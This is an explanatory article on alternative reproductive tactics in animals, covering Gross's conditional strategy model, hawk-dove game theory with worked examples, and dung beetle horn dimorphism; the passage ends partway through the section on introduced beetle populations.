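# Alternative reproductive tactics and condition-dependent fighting

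## Fighters, sneakers and satellites, and the terms for describing them

Alternative reproductive tactics are distinct ways in which members of the same sex in a population obtain matings. In a common pattern, seen in dung beetles of the genus *Onthophagus*, a large male grows horns, guards the entrance to a tunnel with a female inside, and fights other males for her. A small male grows tiny horns or none, digs a side tunnel and tries to reach the female without meeting the guard. The difference seems to come from growth rather than genes. Larvae that grow large become horned adults, and researchers can push a larva towards either form by changing its diet, as the zoologist Mart Gross noted in *Alternative reproductive strategies and tactics* (1996).

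Similar splits occur in damselflies, bees, frogs, lizards, hoofed mammals and many fishes. Taborsky and Brockmann, in *Alternative reproductive tactics and life history phenotypes*, argue that they arise most often where one animal invests heavily in reproduction and a competitor of the same sex can exploit the investment. The guarding beetle invests in horns and in time at the tunnel mouth, while the male in the side tunnel avoids both investments. Intermediate animals tend to do badly because they are too small to win fights and too large to slip past a rival, so selection favours two separate types. Females also have alternative tactics, though less often. A female digger wasp, for instance, may build a nest or take over one that another female built.

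A fighter is a male that uses force or threats to compete for mates. A sneaker obtains fertilisations by stealth and avoids contests. A satellite stays near a calling, paired or territorial male and intercepts matings, sometimes in full view. For example, satellite males of the ruff, a wading bird, share the display courts of resident males. These labels describe only what a male does, and the same behaviour can have different causes in different species.

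### Tactics, strategies and Gross's three classes

Gross distinguishes a tactic from a strategy to separate behaviour from its cause. A tactic is what an individual does or becomes, such as fighting or sneaking. A strategy is the inherited decision rule that assigns tactics to individuals or situations. "Fight when larger than a certain size, otherwise sneak" is one strategy with two tactics, and so is "fight with probability 0.3 and sneak with probability 0.7". In a beetle larva, "decision" refers to a developmental mechanism that responds to body size and sends growth down one path or the other. The word doesn't imply deliberation.

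Gross then sorts the variation within a sex into three classes, according to how a population comes to contain more than one tactic.

| Class | Inherited basis | Selection that maintains the tactics | Average fitness of the tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative strategies | Different genotypes, each with its own strategy | Frequency-dependent | Equal |
| Mixed strategy | One genotype, with tactics drawn at random in fixed proportions | Frequency-dependent | Equal |
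| Conditional strategy | One genotype, with the tactic depending on the individual's status | Status-dependent, with or without frequency-dependent | Unequal, except at the switchpoint |

Under frequency-dependent selection, a tactic's fitness depends on how common it is. Fighters may do better than sneakers when fighters are rare and worse when they are common, and the population then settles at the mixture where both do equally well. Under status-dependent selection, the better tactic depends on the individual's status. A strong male gains more by fighting and a weak male gains more by sneaking, even if the weak male still has fewer offspring than the strong one. The switchpoint is the status at which the two tactics give equal fitness, with males sneaking below it and fighting above it.

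In 1996 Gross could name only a few candidates for genetically distinct strategies, among them the ruff, a swordtail fish and a small marine crustacean. He knew of no documented mixed strategy. To demonstrate one, a researcher would have to show equal fitnesses, frequency-dependent selection, a single genotype and a purely random assignment of tactics. Hundreds of published examples seemed to fit the conditional strategy best, but Gross acknowledged that no study had yet demonstrated every feature his definition requires, including equal fitness at the switchpoint.

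Family resemblance is poor evidence for separate genetic strategies. Body size in dung beetles is probably partly heritable, so horned fathers will tend to have horned sons even if horn growth depends on body size in the same way in every male. Gross therefore asks for evidence that particular alleles determine the tactic and are inherited in Mendelian ratios.

Taborsky and Brockmann doubt that the distinction between tactic and strategy is workable, because researchers mostly observe phenotypes and nearly always lack information about the underlying genotypes. They therefore treat the two words as synonyms and prefer "tactic". They also find "conditional" ambiguous. In a strict sense it covers only animals that can take up either tactic at a given time. In a broad sense it also covers the beetle, whose adult form depends on conditions in early life but cannot change afterwards. Their practical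 objection to separating tactic from strategy is fair, but the question of whether one rule or several produced the behaviour remains, even if it is hard to answer, and Gross's terms at least let researchers ask it. Gross uses "conditional" in the broad sense, so a conditional strategy can produce a choice that lasts a lifetime.

### Condition, status and the ability to win

A conditional strategy needs a cue, and an animal's own size is often a poor one. Condition is an individual's own state, such as its size or energy reserves. Status is its competitive ability relative to the rivals it faces. Gross illustrates the difference with two imaginary groups of the same species. In the first, a 10 cm male lives with a 15 cm male, and the 10 cm male sneaks while the larger one fights. In the second, a 10 cm male lives with a 5 cm male, and the 10 cm male fights. The two 10 cm males have the same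 condition but different status. Both could be following the same rule, but their behaviour would seem inconsistent to anyone who recorded only body length.

A male dung fly guards his female while she lays eggs, and occasionally another male seizes her and the two males struggle for possession. Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker, in *Dung fly struggles*, analysed the outcomes and durations of these struggles and found that males adjust their behaviour to their size relative to the opponent rather than following a strategy fixed by their own size.

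Biologists call the ability to win a fight resource-holding potential. Geoffrey Parker introduced the idea in 1974, under the name "resource holding power", to separate fighting ability from the motivation to persist. The stronger animal can still lose if it has less to gain. Parker (2019), in *So we all choose our own assessment rules?*, restates the "assessor rule" from that early paper, which combines fighting ability and motivation. Each contestant values the resource at V, in units of fitness, and loses fitness at a rate c during the contest; a strong animal has a low c. Contestant B should withdraw if its V/c is smaller than A's. Suppose that A values a female at 2 and loses 1 unit a minute, while B values her at 3 but loses 2 units a minute. A's ratio is 2 and B's is 1.5, so B should withdraw, even though he has more to gain.

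### When a fight pays

A simpler calculation covers a single fight with a winner and a loser. Let a win bring V, let a loss cost C, and let retreat pay 0, all measured in expected offspring. If the rival is certain to fight and the animal wins with probability x, fighting brings on average

xV − (1 − x)C.

This is greater than 0 when x(V + C) > C, which gives the rule

x > C/(V + C).

With V = 2 and C = 6 the threshold is 6/8, or 0.75. An animal with an even chance of winning should stay out of the fight, since it would average 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −2.

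If a male that avoids the fight can still gain S by sneaking, the threshold rises to (C + S)/(V + C). With S = 0.5, it becomes 6.5/8, or about 0.81. Some males that would otherwise fight therefore sneak instead, even though their strength and the value of a win haven't changed.

The rule takes the rival's behaviour as given, but selection acts on the rival too. John Maynard Smith and George Price addressed this problem by looking for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), they asked why animals with dangerous weapons so seldom use them on their own species. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without biting. The accepted explanation was that restraint protects the species, and they wanted to know if it could also benefit the individual.

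Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. A win scored 60 points, a serious injury lost 100, and each dangerous move had a one in ten chance of injuring the opponent. "Hawk" always attacked until it was injured or the opponent left. "Mouse" never attacked and fled from any attack. In a population of hawks, a hawk averaged −19.5 points per contest and a mouse 19.5, so unrestricted fighting was not stable. A type that fought conventionally but struck back when attacked was stable against the other four, although Mouse did equally well beside it. These results depended on a loser having other chances to mate. If an individual has only one battle in its life, retreating unhurt is as bad as serious injury, and Hawk becomes the best strategy.

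The hawk-dove game reduces this to two options. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The logic of asymmetric contests*, give it in the form that follows, with a different letter for the cost of injury. A hawk escalates until it wins or suffers an injury. A dove displays, and retreats if the opponent escalates. Two hawks are equally likely to win, and two doves settle the matter by display, again with equal chances. With V = 2 and C = 6, the payoffs to the animal named in each row are:

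| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −2 | V = 2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

A population of only hawks or only doves is unstable. A rare hawk among doves earns 2 while the doves earn 1, and a rare dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −2. The population settles where both earn the same, which happens when the proportion of hawks is V/C, here one third. A hawk then averages (1/3)(−2) + (2/3)(2) = 0.67 and a dove (1/3)(0) + (2/3)(1) = 0.67, less than the 1 that each would earn if all were doves. The one third may consist of individuals that always fight, or every individual may fight in a third of its contests. These are Gross's first two classes, and the payoffs are the same in both.

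How strong an animal must be for fighting to be worthwhile depends on what its rivals do. The earlier threshold of 0.75 falls if rivals sometimes back down. When one third of them are hawks, an evenly matched animal does equally well by escalating or displaying, so the threshold is 0.5.

### Fighting only when larger

So far the contestants have ignored any difference between them. Maynard Smith and Parker also consider contests in which both animals can see which is larger, and the larger wins a fixed share of escalated fights. If that share is 0.75, the smaller animal still wins a quarter. One possible rule is "fight if larger, retreat if smaller", where retreating means displaying at first and giving way once the rival attacks. Each animal is the larger one in half of its contests.

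Two animals that follow this rule never fight. The larger takes 2 and the smaller gets 0, so each averages 1 over many contests, compared with 0.67 in the population that ignored size. The next table gives the payoffs to a single animal of each type when all its opponents follow the rule.

| Type | When larger | When smaller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights if larger, retreats if smaller | 2 | 0 | 1 |
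| Hawk | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| Dove | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fights one time in three, ignoring size | 1.33 | −1.33 | 0 |

The hawk's payoff of −4 (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 6) comes from attacking a larger animal that fights back. The dove's milder loss comes from sharing the resource with smaller opponents that would have given way if it had attacked. Neither type's payoff reaches 1, so neither can invade.

The rule can also spread when only one animal in the population with one third hawks follows it. When that animal is larger, a third of its rivals fight it, for an average of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0, and it gains 2 from each of the rest, so it averages 1.33. When it is smaller, it displays and averages 0.67. Its overall average is 1, compared with 0.67 for the rest of the population.

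These numbers depend on injury being severe. If C were below 0.67, with V still 2, the smaller animal's one chance in four would exceed C/(V + C), and it would do best to fight every time. Severe injury also makes possible a "paradoxical" rule under which the smaller animal fights and the larger one retreats. Maynard Smith and Parker found that this rule is stable when C/V is greater than the larger animal's chance of winning divided by the smaller's. Both ratios are exactly 3 in the example, so the rule is on the border of stability. A larger animal that broke it would have a 0.75 chance of beating an opponent that fights back, but would gain nothing on average. In the population that ignores size, a rare follower of the paradoxical rule would average only 0.33, so it is hard to see how the rule would get started there. Maynard Smith and Parker thought such rules unlikely in nature but did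 not rule them out.

Real animals do fight, and sometimes the smaller one starts it. Some of these fights result from mistaken assessment, since two animals may each judge themselves the larger. The assumption that every animal is the larger one in half its contests is a deeper problem, because a male smaller than nearly all his rivals would retreat from nearly every contest and leave few offspring or none. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argued that where winning contests plays a major part in reproductive success, selection will not lead an individual to respect a difference that always makes it the loser. Such an animal has little to lose by fighting, which is also why Hawk did best in the species with one battle per lifetime. A sneaking tactic reduces the problem because it gives the small male something to gain by staying out of the fight.

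### Drive and policy

This kind of behaviour has two competing descriptions, as the result of a drive or of a policy. A drive is an internal motivation to fight that is independent of what the fight would gain; *On Aggression*, by the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, gave the idea its best-known form. A policy is a mapping from an agent's situation to the probabilities of its actions. "Fight if larger, retreat if smaller" is a policy, and so is fighting one time in three regardless of size. Maynard Smith and Price similarly described a strategy as a set of rules that assigns probabilities to moves according to what has already happened in the contest. If aggression is a drive, an animal that has gone without a fight might seek one out even with nothing to win, whereas if it is a policy, the animal's readiness to fight should depend on its rivals, its own state and the stakes. The payoffs above explain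 why selection might favour a conditional rule, but they do not identify the mechanism inside the animal, which could carry out such a rule through a motivation to fight that rises and falls with circumstances.

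## How status-dependent selection works

The hawk-dove game assigns payoffs to single contests, whereas Gross's model of status-dependent selection uses the overall fitness that a male obtains from a tactic. The model plots this fitness against the male's status, with a separate curve for each tactic. A strong male gains far more fitness from fighting than a weak one does, so the fighter's curve rises steeply. If sneaking depends less on strength, the sneaker's curve is flatter. The switchpoint is the status at which the two curves cross, so a rule that changes tactic there gives every male the better of his two options.

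The curves need not cross. If even the weakest male gained more by fighting than by sneaking, the population would contain only fighters.

### A worked example

Suppose males are spread evenly in status, s, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. A fighter's relative fitness is 4s. A sneaker's relative fitness is 2(1 − q), where q is the share of males that sneak, because each sneaker gets fewer matings as sneaking becomes more common. For simplicity, a sneaker's status does not affect his fitness.

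Suppose that every male below some status t sneaks. The share of males that sneak is then also t. At the switchpoint the two tactics pay the same, so

4t = 2(1 − t),

which gives t = 1/3. A third of the males sneak, and each has a fitness of 2 × 2/3, or 1.33.

| Status | Fitness from fighting | Fitness from sneaking | Better tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.33 | Sneaking |
| 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | Either |
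| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.33 | Fighting |
| 1 | 4 | 1.33 | Fighting |

The fighters have statuses between 1/3 and 1, and their average fitness is 2.67, twice that of the sneakers.

This switchpoint is stable. If every male below 0.5 sneaked, each sneaker would get 1, and a male of status 0.4 could get 1.6 by fighting, so selection would lower the switchpoint. If only males below 0.2 sneaked, each sneaker would get 1.6, and a male of status 0.3 would do better by sneaking than by fighting, which would get him 1.2.

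### The best of a bad job

Biologists often describe sneakers as making "the best of a bad job", an idea Shuster, in *Alternative Mating Strategies*, credits to Richard Dawkins (1980). The male of status 0.1 fits this description because his fitness of 1.33 is half the fighters' average but more than three times what he would get by fighting.

Comparing the average fitness of fighters and sneakers does not show that sneaking benefits the males that do it, because the two groups are made up of different males. If one sneaker fought while the others carried on as before, his fitness would be 4s, which averages 0.67 over all males below the switchpoint. Sneaking therefore doubles the average fitness of these males, although they still average half the fitness of the fighters.

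This is also why selection doesn't eliminate sneaking. Selection acts on the inherited rule, which males of every status carry. Averaged over all the statuses a male might have, the conditional rule yields 2.22. In the same population, a rare mutant that always fought would average 2, one that always sneaked would average 1.33, and one that sneaked at random one time in three would average 1.78, so none of them could spread.

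The status-dependent selection model does not require sneakers to be the weaker males. Gross suggested that in some species, such as coho salmon, the highest-status males may be the ones that sneak.

### What moves the switchpoint

Anything that raises or lowers one of the fitness curves can move the switchpoint. If a predator catches fighters more easily than sneakers and cuts a fighter's fitness from 4s to 3s, the switchpoint condition becomes 3t = 2(1 − t), and t rises from 0.33 to 0.4. Males with a status between those values now do better by sneaking, although their own strength hasn't changed.

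If sneakers didn't compete with one another, each sneaker's fitness would stay at 1.33 and the switchpoint would rise further, to 1.33/3, or 0.44. But as more males sneak, each sneaker's fitness falls to 1.2, so the switchpoint rises only to 0.4. Gross pointed out that frequency-dependent selection may resist a move of the switchpoint in this way, and that its final position must balance the two kinds of selection.

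He cites an experiment in which male guppies, as expected, courted less and sneaked more when a model predator was nearby, presumably because courtship makes a male easier to catch. Crowding can also shift the switchpoint, which rises if a dense population interferes more with territorial males than with sneakers and falls if it interferes more with sneakers.

Gross proposed testing the model by first locating the switchpoint and then using it to predict how animals will respond to experimental changes. Researchers can alter an animal's status while the fitness curves stay the same, or alter the curves, for instance by adding a predator, while status stays the same. A correlation between size and tactic is weaker evidence because it doesn't show that males on each side of the switchpoint are using the better tactic for their status.

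### When sons resemble their fathers

The example does not yet include inheritance. Fighters make up two thirds of the males and have twice the fitness of sneakers, so they father 80% of the sons. If every son copied his father's tactic, the share of fighters would rise from 67% to 80% in one generation, and sneaking would disappear if the gap in fitness persisted. Real sons often resemble their fathers to some extent, because condition is partly heritable.

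In 1995, Joe Repka and Gross modelled this problem by combining individual condition with the frequency of each tactic. They showed that the two tactics have a single equilibrium proportion even when tactics run in families and yield unequal fitness, as Wiegmann, Angeloni and colleagues explain in *Negative maternal or paternal effects on tactic inheritance under a conditional strategy* (2004). Gross and Repka later showed that the population returns to this proportion after a disturbance.

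The calculation is short. Let p be the share of males that fight and r the fitness of a fighter divided by that of a sneaker. Let a be the share of fighters' sons that become fighters, and b the share of sneakers' sons that do. The share of fighters in the next generation is then

[pra + (1 − p)b] / [pr + (1 − p)].

In the worked example p is 2/3 and r is 2. If a is 3/4 and b is 1/3, the next generation has 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.67 fighters, the same share as before. A quarter of the fighters' sons grow up weak and become sneakers, which makes up for each sneaker fathering fewer sons than a fighter does. If an accident reduced the share of fighters to 0.5, it would rise to 0.61 in the next generation and 0.65 in the one after.

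The formula treats r, a and b as constants, which is a strong assumption. If strong males father most of the sons and strength is heritable, the population should become stronger, and a smaller share of sons should fall below a given size. But status is relative, so even if males generally became larger, some would still be smaller than most of their rivals.

Wiegmann and colleagues extended the model to cases in which sons tend to have the opposite condition from their fathers. In the smallmouth bass population they used as an example, large males spawn at age three, while small males wait and keep growing. About 11% of males spawn at three, and they receive roughly four times as many eggs in their nests as those that wait. Males that wait are larger when they spawn, and larger males spawn earlier in the season. Their sons therefore have longer to grow before their first winter, remain larger,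 and often spawn at three.

Inheritance is difficult to measure directly in a wild population, but the formula limits its possible values. With r at 4 and p at 0.11, it implies that fewer than 11% of the sons of early spawners spawn early, compared with between 11% and 16% of the sons of late spawners. The equilibrium is stable, although after a disturbance the proportion of early spawners swings above and below it before settling within about five generations. The tactics here are ages at first spawning rather than fighting and sneaking, but the bass show that a tactic can persist even when the males that use it tend to have sons that use the other one.

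### Switchpoints that vary and evolve

Gross assumes that all members of a population use the same decision rule. Two males of equal status, facing the same rivals, should therefore choose the same tactic. Hazel, Smock and Johnson had already developed an alternative in 1990, now known as the environmental threshold model, in which the switchpoint is an inherited trait that differs between individuals.

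Lepais, Manicki and colleagues (2017) describe the model's two components in *Genetic architecture of threshold reaction norms for male alternative reproductive tactics*, a study of Atlantic salmon. The first is an underlying trait that varies continuously and is influenced by many genes and the environment. Researchers often use body size as a proxy for it. The second is a genetically determined threshold. An animal develops one tactic if its underlying trait exceeds its own threshold and the other tactic if it doesn't. Sneakers can therefore become more common in a population either because conditions change, putting more males on the sneaking side of their thresholds, or because the thresholds evolve.

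Suppose half the males in the worked example have a genotype that switches from sneaking to fighting at status 0.2, and the other half have one that switches at 0.5. All males below 0.2 sneak and all males above 0.5 fight. Between those values the two genotypes behave differently, so an observer would find both tactics among males of the same status. In total, 35% of the males sneak, and each sneaker gets 1.3. At status 0.4, a male with the lower switchpoint fights and gets 1.6, while a male with the higher one sneaks and gets 1.3. At status 0.25, the sneaker does better because a fighter gets only 1. Averaged over all statuses, males with the lower switchpoint get 2.18 and males with the higher one get 2.15, so the lower switchpoint would slowly spread.

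The difference is small because the genotypes lead to different behavior only in males whose status falls between their switchpoints. Even in a population that switches at 1/3, a male with a switchpoint of 0.25 has an expected fitness less than 1% below that of the others. Selection this weak could leave much genetic variation in place for a long time.

Lepais and colleagues looked for such variation in salmon. Most male Atlantic salmon mature after migrating to sea, but some mature in fresh water while still small and sneak into the nests of the large males. Unlike in the worked example, rapid early growth leads to sneaking. The researchers crossed two females with males of both kinds and released 1,200 young fish into a semi-natural river channel, where they fed on natural prey. Among one female's offspring, 81% of the sons of an early-maturing father matured early in one part of the channel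 and 93% in the other, compared with 12% and 10% of the sons of a sea-going father. Weight in spring differed little between most families, but the thresholds differed greatly. Genetic differences accounted for an estimated 90% of the variation in whether a male matured early.

That percentage shouldn't be applied to wild salmon in general. It comes from four families, and the researchers chose sea-going fathers that had left fresh water in their first year and so were unlikely to have matured early. This choice exaggerates the contrast. The experiment is still good evidence that males of similar size can inherit different switchpoints, which would not happen if all males shared a single rule.

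### Are the average fitnesses really unequal?

Stephen Shuster and Michael Wade criticised the status-dependent model in 2003, and Shuster later restated their case. They rejected the assumption that all individuals carry the same rule, arguing that genetic and environmental differences both influence every trait. If individuals differ genetically, selection should remove variants whose fitness stays below the population average. They therefore expected fighters and sneakers to have equal average fitness over time, and suspected that reported gaps were due to poor measurement.

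Their main complaint about the measurements concerns males that never mate, which are easy to overlook because they have no mates or nests to draw attention to them. Suppose a population has equal numbers of males and females, and each male that mates has five females. Then 80% of males have no mates, and the average male has one. A satellite that obtains just over a fifth of the fertilisations in a single harem does better than this average, but a researcher who compared him only with successful harem holders would conclude that he was doing badly.

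Shuster illustrates the error with a study of green tree frogs by Gerhardt and colleagues, who counted the males that failed to mate as well as those that succeeded. Over three years, 50 of 466 calling males (about 11%) and 7 of 57 satellites (about 12%) mated. Counting only the males that mated might suggest a large advantage for callers, even though the two groups had similar success rates.

He then compared 13 studies of conditional tactics. Eight had concluded that satellites were making the best of a bad job, and none of these reported the number of unmated males. The other five included unmated males, and all found equal fitness. Four of the eight concern a single species of bee, so they are not fully independent, but the pattern has no exceptions even if that species is counted only once. The comparison is good reason to distrust a reported fitness gap when unmated males were not counted,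 but it doesn't show that counting them would have closed the gap in each of the eight studies.

The theoretical part of the criticism is less convincing. In the worked example, the fighters' average of 2.67 includes the unsuccessful ones and is still twice the sneakers' average. Sneaking and fighting must have equal average fitness when they are rival inherited strategies. Under a conditional rule, the same genotype produces both sneakers and fighters, and frequency dependence equalizes their payoffs at the switchpoint rather than on average.

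Shuster's own example supports the same conclusion. He imagines two equally common environments. A sneaker gets 0.5 in both, while a fighter gets 0.25 in the first and 0.75 in the second. If half the males in each environment use each tactic, both tactics average 0.5. But he notes that selection will then make it rare for males to fight in the first environment or sneak in the second. The remaining males get 0.5 by sneaking in the first and 0.75 by fighting in the second, so the averages are no longer equal.

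Tomkins and Hazel (2007), in *The status of the conditional evolutionarily stable strategy*, replied that both sides had made mistakes. In a passage that Shuster quotes, they give two requirements for a conditional strategy to be evolutionarily stable. The cue must predict the better tactic more reliably than chance, and each tactic must do better than the other in some environment. The conditional strategy then has higher fitness than any unconditional competitor, whether or not the two tactics have the same average fitness.

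Tomkins and Hazel, who favour the environmental threshold model, also departed from Gross. According to Shuster, they found that the mean switchpoint usually settles away from the crossing of the fitness curves, where the tactics have unequal fitness. This can happen when status is unevenly distributed. Suppose that switchpoints vary, and that more males have a status just above the crossing than just below it. A genotype that switches too high then puts more males into the wrong tactic than one that switches too low by the same amount. Selection therefore acts more strongly against high switchpoints, and the mean ends up below the crossing. Shuster objected that Tomkins and Hazel had not clearly shown the quantitative relationship between status and fitness behind their result.

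If they are right, a test of equal fitness at the observed switchpoint is less decisive than Gross hoped, because a population could follow a well-adapted conditional strategy and still fail the test.

### More than one switchpoint

In many species, the share of fighters does not rise steadily with status. Genetic variation should not cause this, because it would blur the boundary between tactics but still leave a steady rise. Lee (2005), in *Alternative reproductive tactics and status-dependent selection*, noted that many field studies find a relationship between status and tactic but no single point at which males switch. Lee attributes this to males competing for resources of different quality.

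Suppose three males compete for two territories, one worth 4 and the other worth 1, and stronger males are also better at sneaking. The strongest male takes the good territory. The second could take the poor one, but he sneaks instead because that gets him 1.5. The weakest would get only 0.5 by sneaking, so he takes the poor territory. The strongest and weakest males therefore defend territories, while the middle one sneaks.

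With more grades of territory, the tactics could alternate several times. An observer who recorded status but not territory quality might conclude that males choose at random, even though each follows a definite rule. Lee added that true mixed strategies should become more common as the number of switchpoints increases, so random choice and rule-following may be hard to tell apart in practice.

In this example, the sneaker also does better than one of the territorial males. Lee expected the tactics to differ in average payoff in most species, but he thought it misleading to call one of them inherently worse when payoffs vary so much within each tactic.

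### Sneaking and the risk of extinction

A recent dispute shows that a model's results can depend heavily on whether it lets the switchpoint evolve. Knell and Parrett (2024), in *Alternative reproductive tactics and evolutionary rescue*, simulated populations in a steadily changing environment to find out whether sneaking affects evolutionary rescue, in which a population avoids extinction by adapting quickly enough. Strong competition for mates can speed up adaptation because well-adapted males are in better condition and father more of the young. One might expect sneaking to slow adaptation by letting poorly adapted males father some of them.

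In the simulation, each animal's condition depends on the resources it obtains and on how well its genes match the current environment. Males whose condition is above a set threshold become fighters, and the rest become sneakers. Fighters compete in groups, and each female mates with one of them, usually a male near the top of his group. She may also mate with a sneaker.

Extinction became more likely, as expected, when sneakers could also compete in the groups, but less likely when they could only sneak. Knell and Parrett traced the decrease to the composition of the groups. If every male competes, some groups happen to contain only males in poor condition, and one of them still wins. If the weak males stay out, every group consists of males in fairly good condition, and the best-adapted males father a larger share of the next generation.

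Riederer and Weissing (2025), in *Do alternative reproductive tactics facilitate evolutionary rescue?*, reran the model for 5,000 time steps instead of 500. Without sneaking, all 30 simulated populations died out. With the threshold at 0.25, the value Knell and Parrett had used, most of the 30 survived. At 0.20, all 30 died out, though more slowly than without sneaking. When Riederer and Weissing started the threshold at 0.25 and allowed it to evolve, it fell, and sneaking no longer prevented extinction.

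The threshold fell because sneaking is much less successful than fighting in this model. Under the standard settings, about 40% of males sneak before the environment begins to change. At that point, a female has a 20% chance of mating with a sneaker as well as a fighter, and the sneaker then fathers half of her young on average. Sneakers therefore father about 10% of the offspring, and a typical fighter fathers about six times as many per breeding round as a typical sneaker. Fighters have higher mortality, but many males just below 0.25 would still do better by fighting. The rescue depended on these males not fighting, but selection favoured those that did.

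The type of threshold may also matter, because this one applies to a male's absolute condition, whereas status in Gross's sense is relative to rivals. When the environment changes, every animal's condition declines and more males drop below 0.25, even if their ranking stays the same. A male that compared himself with his rivals would have no reason to stop fighting just because he and his rivals had all become weaker.

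Riederer and Weissing also made sneaking more successful by allowing females to mate with several sneakers when fighters were scarce. Sneaking then failed to prevent extinction even with the threshold held at 0.25, because it no longer kept the genes of poorly adapted males out of the next generation. Knell and Parrett had reported that their result held when sneakers had a better chance of mating, but they had acknowledged that one of their model's weaker assumptions was that females would continue to mate with fighters when fighters became rare.

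Riederer and Weissing also found that sneaking affected population survival only when mutation supplied an intermediate amount of new genetic variation. Populations died out with or without sneaking when mutation supplied too little, and survived either way when it supplied plenty. The intermediate range shifted when the simulation used Mendelian inheritance instead of averaging the parents' traits.

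Riederer and Weissing accept that real switchpoints may sometimes be too high. Evolution takes time, so after a rapid change in the environment a population may still follow a rule that suited earlier conditions. An outdated switchpoint that kept too many males from fighting could help the population survive for the reason Knell and Parrett gave, but one that led too many males to fight could hasten extinction.

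## Horned beetles and bulb mites: weapons that depend on growth

The horned and hornless forms of dung beetle are permanent, and the switchpoint between them is a body size, so researchers can measure it directly. Some mites also develop permanently into one of two forms, with or without a thickened pair of legs that can kill a rival.

### From larval food to horns

A female *Onthophagus* digs a tunnel beneath dung and supplies her larvae with dung balls. The amount and quality of this food largely determine how big a larva grows. Adult beetles don't grow, so a male that was poorly fed as a larva stays small for life.

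In *Environmental control of horn length dimorphism in the beetle Onthophagus acuminatus*, Emlen (1994) varied the amount of food given to larvae of a Panamanian species that lives on howler monkey dung. In both the experimental beetles and the controls, sons' horns depended on the body size they reached and not on their fathers' horns. Genes still influence the body size at which horns appear, and this switchpoint moved quickly when Emlen later bred the same species selectively.

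Moczek, Hunt and colleagues (2002), in *Threshold evolution in exotic populations of a polyphenic beetle*, describe the relation between body size and horns in a related species, *O. taurus*. They measure body size, x, as the width of the thorax and fit the curve

horn length = y₀ + a·xᵇ / (cᵇ + xᵇ).

Here y₀ is the shortest horn length, a is the range of horn lengths and b sets the steepness. At x = c, horn length is halfway through its range, and Moczek and colleagues take c as the switchpoint. For one sample from North Carolina, y₀ is 0.39, a is 4.04, b is 34.75 and c is 4.99 mm. A male 4.8 mm wide then has horns of about 1.2 mm, and a male 5.2 mm wide has horns of about 3.7 mm, so an 8% increase in width triples horn length. *Evolution and plasticity of morph‐specific integration in the bull‐headed dung beetle* reports that intermediate males exist but are so rare that the two forms of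 *O. taurus* were first described as separate species.

Hormones are involved in the response. Emlen and Nijhout (2001), in *Hormonal control of male horn length dimorphism in Onthophagus taurus*, applied methoprene, a synthetic mimic of an insect hormone, to final-stage larvae that were still feeding. The treatment shifted the body size at which horns appeared.

A steep curve doesn't prove that each larva switches between two programmes of growth. *Continuous phenotypic modulation explains male horn allometry in three dung beetle species* argues that horn growth varies continuously with body size and only looks like a switch. This distinction matters a good deal for the study of development but less for the theory of tactics, because a steep continuous response also leaves most males with either long horns or almost none.

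### Guards and side tunnels

Dung beetles fight and mate underground. To watch them, Emlen built chambers from two panes of glass 5 mm apart, filled them with soil and lit them with red light, which the beetles cannot detect (*Alternative reproductive tactics and male-dimorphism in the horned beetle Onthophagus acuminatus*, 1997).

In nine trials, Emlen put one horned male, one hornless male and one female into a chamber. The horned male evicted his rival and guarded the tunnel every time, and all nine hornless males dug side tunnels. Horned males obtained 9 of the 12 matings he saw. This ratio may understate the success of hornless males in the forest, because casts of natural tunnels showed that one side tunnel often meets several guarded ones, whereas each chamber held a single female.

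Most attempts to sneak fail. In all his observations, guards caught and evicted the intruder in 30 of 43 entries. But a sneaker needs only about two minutes to mate, and he leaves immediately afterwards. After an eviction, hornless males usually stayed nearby and tried again (27 of 34 cases), while horned males almost always left to look for another tunnel (30 of 31).

Hornless males can also guard. When Emlen left seven of them alone with a female, all seven stayed in the tunnel and mated repeatedly, as did five horned males in the same situation. A hornless male's behaviour therefore depends on whether a rival is present, even though horns are permanent.

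Emlen also staged fights to separate the effects of body size and horn length. The larger male won nine of ten contests between males with horns of equal length. In 26 pairs of equal body size, the male with longer horns was more likely to win when the difference in horn length was greater. Emlen always put the expected loser into the tunnel first, so the expected winner never had the advantage of already holding it.

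A large male therefore gains from both his horns and his size. A small male would lose most fights anyway, and horns may hinder him in narrow tunnels. *Horn possession reduces maneuverability in the horn-polyphenic beetle, Onthophagus nigriventris* reports such an effect in another species.

### Whether the fitness curves cross

The staged fights indicate that guarding pays better for larger males, but they don't show whether the guards' fitness curve crosses the sneakers' curve.

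Hunt and Simmons (2001), in *Status-dependent selection in the dimorphic beetle Onthophagus taurus*, estimated how fitness varies across the two forms, to their knowledge the first such estimate for any species. They concluded that the results supported a conditional strategy shaped by status-dependent selection. Buzatto, Tomkins and Simmons (2012), in *Maternal effects on male weaponry*, still described it as the only study that had directly assessed the shape of these fitness curves. The direct evidence that the curves cross in beetles is therefore favourable but limited.

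Natural variation also limits what researchers can learn from such curves. To show that a small male does better by sneaking, they need to know how he would have done with horns, but small horned males are very rare, as are large hornless ones. Each tactic's curve is therefore hardest to measure on the side of the switchpoint where the theory needs it for comparison.

Sneakers take fertilisations from guards as well as from each other, so guards' fitness also falls when sneakers become common. Hunt and Simmons (2002) used sterile males to work out which male had fathered a female's offspring, and found that a horned male's share declined as the number of sneakers rose. This differs from the worked example in the previous section, where only the sneakers' fitness fell as they became more common.

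If a sneaker reaches the female, his sperm still have to compete with the guard's. Across the species in *Sperm competition games between sneaks and guards* (2007), hornless males generally had larger testes than horned males, so some of the resources they don't use to grow weapons may go into sperm.

### One species with two switchpoints

*O. taurus* comes from the Mediterranean region. It reached North Carolina by accident in the early 1970s. Australian authorities released it at least 36 times between 1969 and 1983 to control dung. By the late 1990s, males in the two introduced populations grew horns at different body sizes.

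Moczek and colleagues measured 958 wild males from four sites. They also bred beetles from both regions for two generations in one laboratory room, with the same food and treatment. A difference caused only by local conditions should have disappeared in the laboratory-bred beetles.

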